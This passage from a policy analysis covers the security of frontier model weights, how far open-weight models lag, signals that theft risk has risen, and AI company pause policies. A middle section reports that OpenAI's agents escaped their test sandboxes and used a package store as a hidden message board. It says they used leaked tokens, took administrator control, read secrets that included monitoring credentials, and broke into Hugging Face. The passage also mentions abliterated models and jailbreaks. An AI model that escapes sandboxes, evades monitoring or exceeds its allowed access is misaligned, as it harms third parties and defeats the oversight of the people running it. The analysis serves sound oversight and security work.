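None of these reports describes a theft of weights, so Anthropic could end the group's access. But the group apparently had access to the model for at least two weeks. Someone looking for flaws in a particular bank's software could have done a lot in that time, and would have kept the results after the access ended.

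David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The risk does grow with the number of organizations. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 1-in-1,000 chance each month of letting an outsider in, independently of the others. Over six months, the chance of at least one leak is about 26 percent with 50 organizations and about 70 percent with 200. Lindner also concluded that China must already have got in. This leak doesn't establish that, because the group that gained access had a contractor's help and inside information, but nobody outside Anthropic can rule it out.

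Vetted users may also misuse the model themselves. Such misuse is hard to detect in cybersecurity, because a request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whether the person means to fix it or exploit it. The Hacktron researchers broke into OpenAI using a version of Claude for vetted professionals, and a criminal who had passed the same vetting could have made similar requests.

After vetting, the developer depends on monitoring, where a closed model has an advantage. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes accounts that used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic banned and reported the accounts, which it could do partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees.

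### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation requires only customer accounts, not a break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Chinese companies of large distillation campaigns. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration has weighed sanctions in response.

In a post Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that distillation takes much less computing than training from scratch. He thinks it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the US frontier, though not level with it. Anthropic and OpenAI both compete with the companies they accuse of distillation, and outsiders can't inspect the customer records that would show how large the campaigns were.

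Restricted access gives some protection against this, since a copier can learn only from the answers it gets. Someone who distils Fable 5 should pick up much of its general skill but fewer of the hacking techniques it refuses to demonstrate. This protection is probably weaker than that suggests, because Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. A copier who gains that general skill may therefore gain much of the hacking ability too.

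### How far behind are open models?

Competitors also catch up through their own research, and confidentiality loses most of its value once one of them publishes a similar model. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, estimated that they were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

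If AISI's range holds for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model should match its cyber ability between early August and early November 2026. On June 2, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class in 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. That forecast is considerably more optimistic than AISI's measurement, because its dates are later even though it covers closed models as well as open ones. It could still be right, since a lag measured on earlier models may not hold for a model that was unusually far ahead.

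The lag can also be much shorter on particular tasks. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Moonshot said K3 still trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but did better than Fable 5, released less than two months earlier, at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Moonshot ran the comparison and chose to publish it, so it is weaker evidence than a government test, but developers still have reason to be wary of treating four months as a minimum.

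An open model's own safeguards add little time. Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an "abliterated" version, one altered to stop refusing requests. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, lists more than 8,000 models under that word. Mindgard also jailbroke an earlier Kimi model in a week without altering its weights.

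These lags describe when the public gets an ability, so they matter most for amateurs and ordinary criminals, who have to wait for someone else to publish a model. A state with enough chips and researchers can train its own without telling anyone. Amodei thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret for its military and security services. Restricting access to an American model can hinder such training only by making the American model harder to distil.

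### What a five-month lead is worth

Take a lag of five months, which is within AISI's range, and the invented 2 percent monthly chance of theft from the twelve-month calculation above. The chance of a theft before an open equivalent appears is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 percent,

compared with 21.5 percent over a full year. The developer looks safer, but only because its protection now lasts five months.

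The weights are also at risk of theft before anyone outside the developer knows what the model can do. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before announcing it. If a developer holds a finished model for two months before release and rivals match it five months after release, the weights need protection for seven months, and the chance of theft rises to about 13 percent.

A short lead also reduces the harm that a theft adds. Suppose a stolen copy causes $2 billion of harm each month until an open equivalent appears. A theft on the first day then causes $10 billion of harm, as in the earlier example, but a theft one month before the end causes only $2 billion. If thefts happen on average halfway through a month, the expected harm over the five months is about $490 million, compared with about $960 million if every theft caused the full $10 billion. The developer in the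 earlier example would accept $500 million of expected harm a year, so it could now just about go ahead.

Passing this way is uncomfortable because the developer's security is no better than before. The theft adds less harm only because everyone will soon have the ability anyway, and the calculation leaves out whatever happens after that. The calculation is correct as an estimate of marginal risk, the kind NIST asks for, but it doesn't measure how safe the public is.

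The lag also means that a developer can't wait until it has a dangerous model to improve its security. If a developer with a five-month lead began work on SL5 on release day, an open equivalent would appear before it finished, even if it activated SL5 in six months, as the draft standard intends. The developer needs the security in place before training and must maintain it, because each new model starts another period in which theft matters.

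### What defenders did with the time

A few months' lead could still be valuable if people use it to fix the flaws that a dangerous model would exploit. This is the main justification for Glasswing, and the early results were mixed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May 22 progress report, says that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

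Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 possible serious flaws in more than 1,000 projects. Reviewers, mostly at independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, including some whose severity only Claude had assessed, and 75 of these had been fixed. Anthropic had yet to report another 827. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

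Maintainers fixed 75 flaws in the six and a half weeks after the announcement, or about 50 a month. At that rate, fixing the remaining flaws, reported and unreported, would take more than two years. To finish within five months of the announcement, maintainers would have had to work about seven times as fast for the rest of that time. The early rate probably understates what they can do, since Anthropic's disclosure policy gives them 90 days and Anthropic's count misses some unannounced fixes. But a fix protects people only after they install it, and many organizations are slow to install fixes.

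There is little independent evidence on how much has improved since. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software vulnerabilities, reviewed the published results after five months. It accepted that AI tools are very useful for finding flaws, but found many discrepancies in Anthropic's data, which covered only a small fraction of the findings.

Giving more defenders access also weakens the restriction. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations will need the most advanced cyber tools. Supplying them all would be close to a public release, except that users would have to register. OpenAI argued in April that confining access to a few approved partners misses the central challenge, because attackers will use whatever models they can get. It wants to reach small hospitals and water utilities, which badly need the help, through intermediaries such as security vendors. But each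 intermediary adds another place where access can leak, as it did through Anthropic's vendor.

### The companies that defended open weights

On July 24, 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and dozens of other companies published a letter urging US policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. Kimi K3 had just come out, and the US government was considering action against Chinese models. The letter had 77 signatories at first (PPC Land) and 235 by August 2 (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Google and OpenAI joined within days, although both sell mostly closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026), but Anthropic did not sign.

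Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Its signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI regardless, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They ask policymakers to distinguish ordinary distillation, which many developers use to improve their own models, from unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models.

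Hugging Face's experience that month supports the argument about defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, the company tried to investigate with closed models such as Claude Opus and Fable, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. A trusted access programme might have solved the problem if Hugging Face had already enrolled, but a company in the middle of an attack has little time to apply. The Mythos leak supports the letter's point that closed models can be breached, though Anthropic could at least end that breach.

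Amodei agreed with much of the letter, including its call for targeted measures on distillation. He rejected the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, for example, he argued that a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while a defence would take years to organize. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, rather than a ban on open-weight models.

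Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia sells the chips and Microsoft rents out the computers that open models run on. The two sides also act more alike than their argument suggests. Eight of Glasswing's eleven launch partners signed the letter, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, and OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber functions less than two months after signing. Most of these companies evidently accept that a developer may hold back its own dangerous model, but object to the government stopping others from publishing one.

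For hacking, much depends on whether maintainers can fix flaws before open models can find them, and the figures from May are not encouraging. For biology, a five-month lead would run out long before a defence that takes years was ready. Some of Amodei's other proposals are meant to lengthen the lead by keeping advanced chips out of China and stopping large-scale distillation. He acknowledges that his proposed tests would have to be global to work, which means the Chinese government would have to take part.

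## Which signals show that the risk of unauthorized access has risen?

Under NIST's 2025 draft, a developer whose model relies on confidentiality should adjust or halt development once it is "made aware of an increased risk of unauthorized access". The developer has to infer that risk from events such as a phishing email, a supplier's security bulletin or a surprising test result, and some of these are much stronger evidence than others.

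The signals fall into four kinds. Interest means somebody seems to want the model, such as when attackers send phishing emails to particular employees, approach staff or probe the network. Opportunity means there may be a way in, such as a newly discovered flaw, a failed security test, a breached supplier or a suspect insider. Value means the model has become more dangerous, so the same security is no longer enough. Loss means somebody has confirmed that the weights, or the information needed to recreate the model, have been copied.

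| Kind | Who is likely to see it | How early | How often it is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | Security staff, the employees approached, intelligence agencies | Often months before a theft | Very often |
| Opportunity | Hired testers, outside researchers, suppliers, an insider's colleagues | Before a theft, if defenders find the weakness first | Flaws are usually real but seldom lead to the weights; suspicions about insiders are usually wrong |
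| Value | The developer's testers, later government institutes and customers | Before release, if the developer tests during training | Sometimes, especially with cheap tests |
| Loss | Staff who check outgoing data, or an outsider who finds the copy | Too late to prevent the theft | Rarely, but many thefts may produce no signal at all |

The last column is a judgement, since no developer appears to publish how often its security alarms turn out to be false.

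### How much a signal should change the estimate

A signal is useful to the extent that it is more common during an attack than at other times. Take a developer that faces a serious campaign to steal its weights in 10 percent of quarters. (All the figures in this example are invented.) Targeted phishing turns up in 60 percent of the quarters with a campaign and in 20 percent of those without one. Out of 100 quarters, 10 have a campaign and 6 of these have phishing. The other 90 have no campaign, but 18 of them have phishing anyway. When the developer sees phishing, the chance that a campaign is under way is therefore

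6 / (6 + 18) = 25 percent.

An unexplained login to the system that stores the weights is rarer but much more informative. Suppose it occurs in 30 percent of quarters with a campaign and 1 percent of quarters without one. The same calculation then gives a probability of a campaign of 3 / (3 + 0.9), or about 77 percent.

This is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply with odds. The odds of a campaign start at 1 to 9. Phishing is three times as common with a campaign as without one, so it multiplies the odds by 3. The login multiplies them by 30. If both happen in the same quarter and are linked only through the campaign, the odds become 10 to 1, or about 91 percent.

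Hugging Face noticed the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents when it correlated several signals. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system in which a language model sorts security records to separate real signals from "the daily noise".

The next table shows what would happen if the developer halted work for the quarter whenever it saw a given signal.

| Signal | Seen with a campaign | Seen without one | Chance of a campaign | Quarters halted, of 100 | Halted needlessly | Campaigns missed, of 10 |
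|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted phishing | 60% | 20% | 25% | 24 | 18 | 4 |
| Phishing far above its usual level | 40% | 5% | 47% | 8.5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Unexplained login | 30% | 1% | 77% | 3.9 | 0.9 | 7 |
| Phishing and login together | 18% | 0.2% | 91% | 2 | 0.2 | 8.2 |

None of these signals makes a good alarm alone. Halting for phishing would stop work in almost one in four quarters, usually needlessly, and still miss four in ten campaigns. Halting only for the login would rarely stop work needlessly but would miss seven in ten. A developer needs better detection to keep both needless halts and missed campaigns low, because changing the threshold can't achieve both.

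### Should attacker interest alone halt work?

Attackers target AI developers' staff. In October 2024, OpenAI reported that a group it suspected was based in China had sent its employees phishing emails, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. OpenAI said its security systems had blocked the emails to corporate accounts. The attempt was not very surprising, since the leading developers are obvious targets.

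In the example, phishing occurs in only 20 percent of quiet quarters. But if a famous developer gets targeted phishing every quarter, with or without a serious campaign, then seeing it multiplies the odds by 1 and the estimate stays at 10 percent. Interest is informative only when it changes from its usual level, which is why the surge in the table is a stronger signal than phishing alone.

Warnings from politicians have been just as constant. In May 2025 the House Judiciary Committee was already studying how to stop the theft of model weights (The Washington Times, 2025). Thirteen months later, another House committee heard warnings that Chinese economic espionage now targets AI (Magnier, 2026). These warnings may well be right, but a rule that halted development whenever a credible person said that China wanted American models would have halted it for the whole period.

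There is still something to be said for acting on interest. It comes early, and a developer that waits for an unexplained login may find the thief already inside. Whether that justifies a halt depends on how close the developer already is to its limit. Suppose a serious campaign succeeds in stealing the weights 2 percent of the time, and ignore thefts by any other route. The chance of theft in a quarter is then 0.2 percent normally, 0.5 percent after phishing and about 1.5 percent after the login. The developer in the earlier twelve-month calculation could tolerate about 0.43 percent a month, or 1.3 percent a quarter. It should keep working after the phishing and stop after the login. (The login probably justifies stopping more strongly than that, because a thief who has got so far is likelier than average to succeed.)

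If campaigns succeed 10 percent of the time, phishing alone takes the risk to 2.5 percent, which is over the limit. So attackers' interest can justify halting work. But this developer's risk was already 1 percent before the phishing, which left hardly any margin, and it would now have to stop in about one quarter in four. It would do better to fix its security once than to stop and restart work as phishing rises and falls.

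A halt triggered by signs of attackers' interest would also be easy to abuse, because a rival or a hostile government could stop a company's most important project by sending a few hundred phishing emails. More sensible responses to ordinary phishing are to search the logs, warn staff and check who has recently opened sensitive files.

Good evidence that a state agency is targeting a developer deserves a stronger response than other signs of interest if the developer built its security to stop criminals. It means the developer prepared for the wrong attacker. RAND would say the developer should have expected states from the start. If it decided to build the model on the assumption that states would not target it, it no longer has grounds to continue.

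### Flaws and suppliers

A newly discovered flaw is usually real, so its importance depends on what an attacker could reach through it. A flaw in a public forum may lead only to chat accounts, which is all that Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI is known to have reached. If the flaw is in the software that controls access to the weights, that would be a reason to stop development the same day. The developer therefore needs an up-to-date record of which systems connect to which, or it will have to trace those connections while the flaw is still open.

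An AI developer also often depends on someone else to find the problem. In 2024 Hugging Face detected that an outsider might have obtained secrets from Spaces, its service for hosting demonstrations of AI programs. SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform* reports that these secrets included tokens, which work much like passwords for programs. Hugging Face revoked the tokens, emailed the affected users and published the news on a Friday. It had detected the possible intrusion earlier that week, so for a time it knew about a risk that most of its customers didn't. It gave no details of who was behind the intrusion or how many people were affected, which would have made it hard for a customer to decide whether to pause any work.

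SC Media also describes an earlier warning from December 2023, when the company Lasso Security found more than 1,600 Hugging Face tokens exposed on the platform and on GitHub, a code-sharing site, putting organizations including Microsoft and Google at risk. Tokens were still exposed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and used some of them in their attack.

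In April 2026, a group got into Claude Mythos Preview using a contractor's access and information stolen from another AI company. A breach at a supplier can therefore raise the risk of unauthorized access even if no weights were stored there, because the intruder may learn where to look next.

### Suspect insiders

An insider may leave few signs until the files are already taken. In the best-known prosecution, the US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets in March 2024. According to the indictment, he copied confidential files about the chips and software of Google's AI data centres to a personal account over about a year, and Google discovered this months after that period ended. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The files were not model weights, but information of this kind helps someone build a competing system.

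Stricter screening for insider threats produces many false alarms. Suppose that one employee in 1,000 is a thief, and that a screening program flags 90 percent of thieves and 2 percent of honest staff. It will flag about 21 of every 1,000 employees, and each of them has about a 4 percent chance of being the thief. A company that halted training after every flag would struggle to finish a model. It can respond to weak suspicion in less disruptive ways, for instance by removing the person's access to the weights while it investigates.

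In April 2026, Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks wrote to nine AI companies about Chinese espionage. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards* says they asked how each company manages insider threats and whether it would notify the government of a security threat. According to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026), they also asked how many Chinese nationals each company employs, how many of them have privileged access to weights, and how that number has changed.

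It is useful to know how many staff of every nationality have access, and whether that number has changed. Nationality is a poor signal, since it doesn't change when someone decides to steal and nearly everyone it singles out is innocent. Magnier reports that some witnesses at the June hearing cautioned against broad anti-China measures. The companies had until May 20 to answer the senators, but any answers they gave do not appear to be public.

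### When the model itself becomes more dangerous

Value signals come from testing the model, not from monitoring the network. In the arithmetic at the start, doubling the harm from a theft roughly halved the chance of theft that a developer could accept. A biology or hacking test result may therefore require stronger security, even if the security team is already doing its job well. The team can respond only if the colleagues who run those tests share the result.

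OpenAI responded to such a signal in 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives two reasons for tightening control over access to weights and strengthening other safeguards. The reasons are the July incident and the capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. The second reason would have applied even without an attack.

A developer can usually get this signal early, because it can test a model while it is still training. NIST suggests testing more often during development when forecasts of a model's abilities are uncertain and the model might need stronger safeguards. NIST also warns that cheap tests may indicate dangerous abilities that more realistic tests don't confirm, and it advises following up a worrying or unclear result with more expensive tests. A false alarm then leads to some extra testing, but continuing to train in the meantime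 is risky if the alarm turns out to be right.

Outsiders mostly learn late or not at all that a company has a model more worth stealing, because its most capable model is often one it hasn't announced. In August 2026, the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) published questions that included how hard it would be for China to steal the weights of the most powerful undisclosed models. People without inside information can't say how much protection such a model needs.

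The signal can sometimes come from a government. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*, a Polish report on a British parliamentary hearing, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic said they would respond if British intelligence or the UK's AI Security Institute warned them about a dangerous model. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said the company would check the warning at once and could pause the model's deployment or training. Anthropic's representative said it would withdraw a model if one of the agencies presented convincing evidence. Both said they don't always control a model that another company hosts. These are stated intentions, and the word "convincing" leaves Anthropic a lot of discretion.

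### Confirmed copying and the Khanna letters

Confirmation that someone has copied a model's weights is the clearest signal, but it comes too late to prevent that theft, and the developer can't take the weights back. The developer can still keep the thief from getting the next model by the same route, which is a strong reason to halt work on that model until the developer has found and closed the route.

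Very few thefts of model weights are publicly known. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report by Alper in French translation, contrasts them with the many cases of alleged distillation. On September 30, 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get illegal access to their model weights, and for information on their protections against such attempts. He warned that a hostile non-state group that stole an advanced model's weights could endanger all of humanity.

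These points are consistent with each other. Thefts can be catastrophic and rare, or common and mostly undetected, and too little information is public to tell which. If the companies reported how many attempts they found, how far each one got and how they detected it, someone could begin to replace the invented percentages above with real ones.

A count of attempts alone would be much less useful. A company that counts every phishing email could report thousands, while one that counts only break-ins near the weights could report none. The company with the worst detection might also look safest. Khanna would have to define what counts as an attempt and ask how each company looks for attempts.

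The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and no reply appears to have become public in the week since. They have shared some information of this kind before. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun exchanging information to detect distillation by the spring of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. They have a stronger motive to cooperate on distillation than on break-ins, because distillation also harms their business and reporting a break-in embarrasses the company.

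### The warnings of May 2026

A developer can have good signals and still not act on them, as happened at OpenAI in the two months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Agents are models that take actions on a computer to complete a task. OpenAI trained and tested its agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers, many of which were supposed to have no internet access. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran on its own network.

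On May 12 an agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Others found the note and left their own, using Artifactory as a message board. The next day another agent, whose experiment did have limited internet access, looked for the same file on Hugging Face. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that this agent used a Hugging Face user's token that someone had already exposed publicly.

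In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, told Reuters that OpenAI's agents had compromised two Hugging Face accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, starting on May 13. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that he and other researchers thought this looked like an attempt to find a way in, though they stressed that they had no evidence it succeeded. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the May 13 event, but the researchers said the probing went beyond what OpenAI had described.

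The main warnings inside OpenAI, by OpenAI's account, were these.

| Date | What the agents had done | Who noticed at the time | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | Reached the internet from tests that did not allow it | An internal team | The tests continued |
| June 27 | Scanned the research network for ways to move through it | A monitoring tool, then responders, who traced it to the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
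| July 5 | Taken administrator control of Artifactory and overloaded it | Monitoring systems, then responders | OpenAI took Artifactory offline, revoked credentials, blocked known routes and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |

The agents found another way out on July 8 and were inside Hugging Face's systems by July 11. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI learned on July 20 that its own agents were responsible, after an alert about their other activity on its network.

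It is hard to say how much an earlier response would have changed. OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI did, though Wiedermann-Moeller also thinks that catching the May activity could have prevented the later attack. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the July break-in with some other activity its agents carried out on Hugging Face on May 26. But the model that did most of the damage in July had trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open, so closing them in May would at least have given it less practice.

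The agents were looking for answers to their tests, not model weights, and no outside attacker was involved. The episode is still an opportunity signal, because a thief who got into the same research network might have used the same weaknesses. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents later gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets.

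The strength of a signal depended on who saw it. To Hugging Face, a few strange files from ordinary accounts looked like the minor anomalies it sees every day. OpenAI had far better evidence by late May because an agent had reached the internet from a test that forbade it, which should never happen. That is closer to the unexplained login in the earlier example than to the phishing email. The team that noticed had good reason to ask for the tests to stop.

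The June alert may have been easier to dismiss because it came from a hacking test, where people expect to see hacking. But the responders had correctly worked out that the agents were using Artifactory to get into other parts of the network, and they let it continue. A week later, the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, even though OpenAI's own responders had identified it.

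It is unclear whether OpenAI had been "made aware" of an increased risk, in the words of NIST's draft, because some employees had been aware since May but those in charge of the response apparently had not. When a trigger depends on an organization's awareness, work can continue without anyone deciding that it should. To prevent this, the organization needs a named person to receive each signal, a deadline for judging it, and someone with the authority to stop the work.

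An absence of alarms is also weak evidence of safety if nobody knows that the monitoring is working. House Democrats cited a Reuters report that monitoring had been disconnected in some earlier tests and asked OpenAI for details of each case (Office of Representative Casar's *Oversight letter to OpenAI*). The secrets that the agents read in July included credentials for the tool that raised the alert. A developer that loses its monitoring, or finds that an intruder could have tampered with it, should treat that as an opportunity signal and stop relying on the absence of alarms.

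## What do company policies and laws say would trigger a pause?

A developer is more likely to stop in time if it has decided beforehand what it would stop for and who gives the order. In October 2023, days before hosting an international summit on AI safety, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a list of voluntary practices for developers. One was to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each, and prepare to pause development or deployment if a model reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready.

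The UK government wanted thresholds specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It also suggested lower warning thresholds so that developers would not overshoot the important ones. It advised developers to assess risks before training as well as before release, because a dangerous model can do harm if someone steals or leaks it. NIST's halt rule is based on the same reasoning.

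Most frontier AI developers now publish a safety policy. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists the security of model weights and the conditions for halting development as separate elements. A capability threshold usually connects the two. Once tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer is supposed to have a certain level of security.

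### OpenAI's halt at the Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. It is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes existing dangers significantly worse, for example by helping someone with basic training make a known biological weapon, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. In hacking, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

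At the High level, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model, but it requires security controls during development. The earlier requirement makes sense because someone could steal a model before its release. For AI that speeds up AI research, security controls are the only safeguard OpenAI requires at this level.

At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development whether or not it plans a release. It had not specified these safeguards when it wrote the framework, so in all three areas it must "halt further development" until it does. Read literally, that instruction would let OpenAI resume development just by writing a standard, but another part of the framework also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. OpenAI judges what is sufficient.

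An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members and makes the final decision, with or without the group's involvement. So the person who would order a halt also runs the business it would delay. A board committee can review the final decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI may also adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm this rigorously and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

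OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On September 1, 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level in hacking. The 2025 version appears to have still been in force at the time. Two weeks earlier, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported that a rewrite was under way.

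OpenAI has since published parts of a replacement. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an aspiration and was still writing the framework that would make it a rule. By November 18, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before release.

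These reviews are closer to NIST's 2024 procedure than a capability threshold is, because the developer has to satisfy itself before each step. But a review at the end of research does not by itself stop training if security fails halfway through. The Safety Advisory Group "may" also examine the decisions, which leaves open how often it does.

### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge

Anthropic used to promise more than OpenAI. Until early 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy included a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on GovAI's website, the policy specified the safety and security measures needed to keep risk acceptable at each capability level, and Anthropic had committed to pausing if it did not have them.

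Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, announced on February 24 (Anthropic, 2026), and has not restored it in the four revisions since. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

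Anthropic gives a collective action problem as the reason. The public's risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

The two lists differ a good deal on security:

| Capability threshold | What Anthropic plans for itself | What it recommends for the industry |
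|---|---|---|
| Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons | At least its present protections, called ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| A substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Security that holds against well-resourced attackers, probably around RAND's SL4 |
| Automating AI research, or dramatically speeding it up | Ambitious security research, and records of all critical development work that AI checks for threats | Security that holds even against users backed by top-tier states, probably around SL4, and controls on insiders up to the chief executive |

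In the first row, the two columns are nearly the same, and Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard continuously. In the last row, Anthropic promises to research security against the world's best-resourced attackers but not to achieve it, adding that it cannot "unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced". RAND's view that SL5 was out of reach in 2024 supports some of this caution, but it gives less reason for falling short of SL4, which RAND did not rule out.

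ASL-3 also has a gap, because in May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer requires protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that the biological danger at this level comes from many people getting an unguarded model, which is more likely through a widely shared jailbreak than through theft, and that the few employees able to steal the weights therefore added little risk. This is reasonable if an insider keeps or sells a single copy, but an insider who put the weights online would give everybody an unguarded model. RAND's SL3, by comparison, is meant to stop an employee with good access.

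#### When Anthropic would still delay

In an appendix to its policy, Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment as needed in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
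- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then match or exceed their protection as far as it can tell.

The policy does not require a delay in the case between these, where at least one competitor is close behind and is careless, or Anthropic can't tell how careful that competitor is. This is probably the most common case. An April revision added that Anthropic may pause anyway, and Anthropic says in the policy that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

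The threshold is hard to define precisely. Anthropic would consider it met if AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observed or expected AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research. Doubling the rate means two years of progress in one, so if efficiency and computing power together normally multiply a model's effective training by 9 in a year, they would instead multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

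In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing with the US securities regulator, in which the company based its decision on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. Eight days earlier, in a previous version of the filing, Anthropic had warned only that the threshold might be near, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. Zinner also notes that in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the decision, Anthropic concluded with some uncertainty that this model does not meet the threshold.

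A pledge like the old one would have required a company to stop if it reached a threshold without the matching security. The current policy instead calls for the work in the middle column of the table, along with tests of the models' behaviour and published reports that outsiders may have to review. It requires a delay only in the two situations in the appendix. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei thinks the leading US companies are often only a few months apart. That would make it hard for Anthropic to show that no competitor will catch up soon.

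Anthropic then postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to better protect its weights. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. So a company can pause without a rule requiring it, but the old pledge let outsiders tell when Anthropic should have paused and had not.

#### The reaction to version 3

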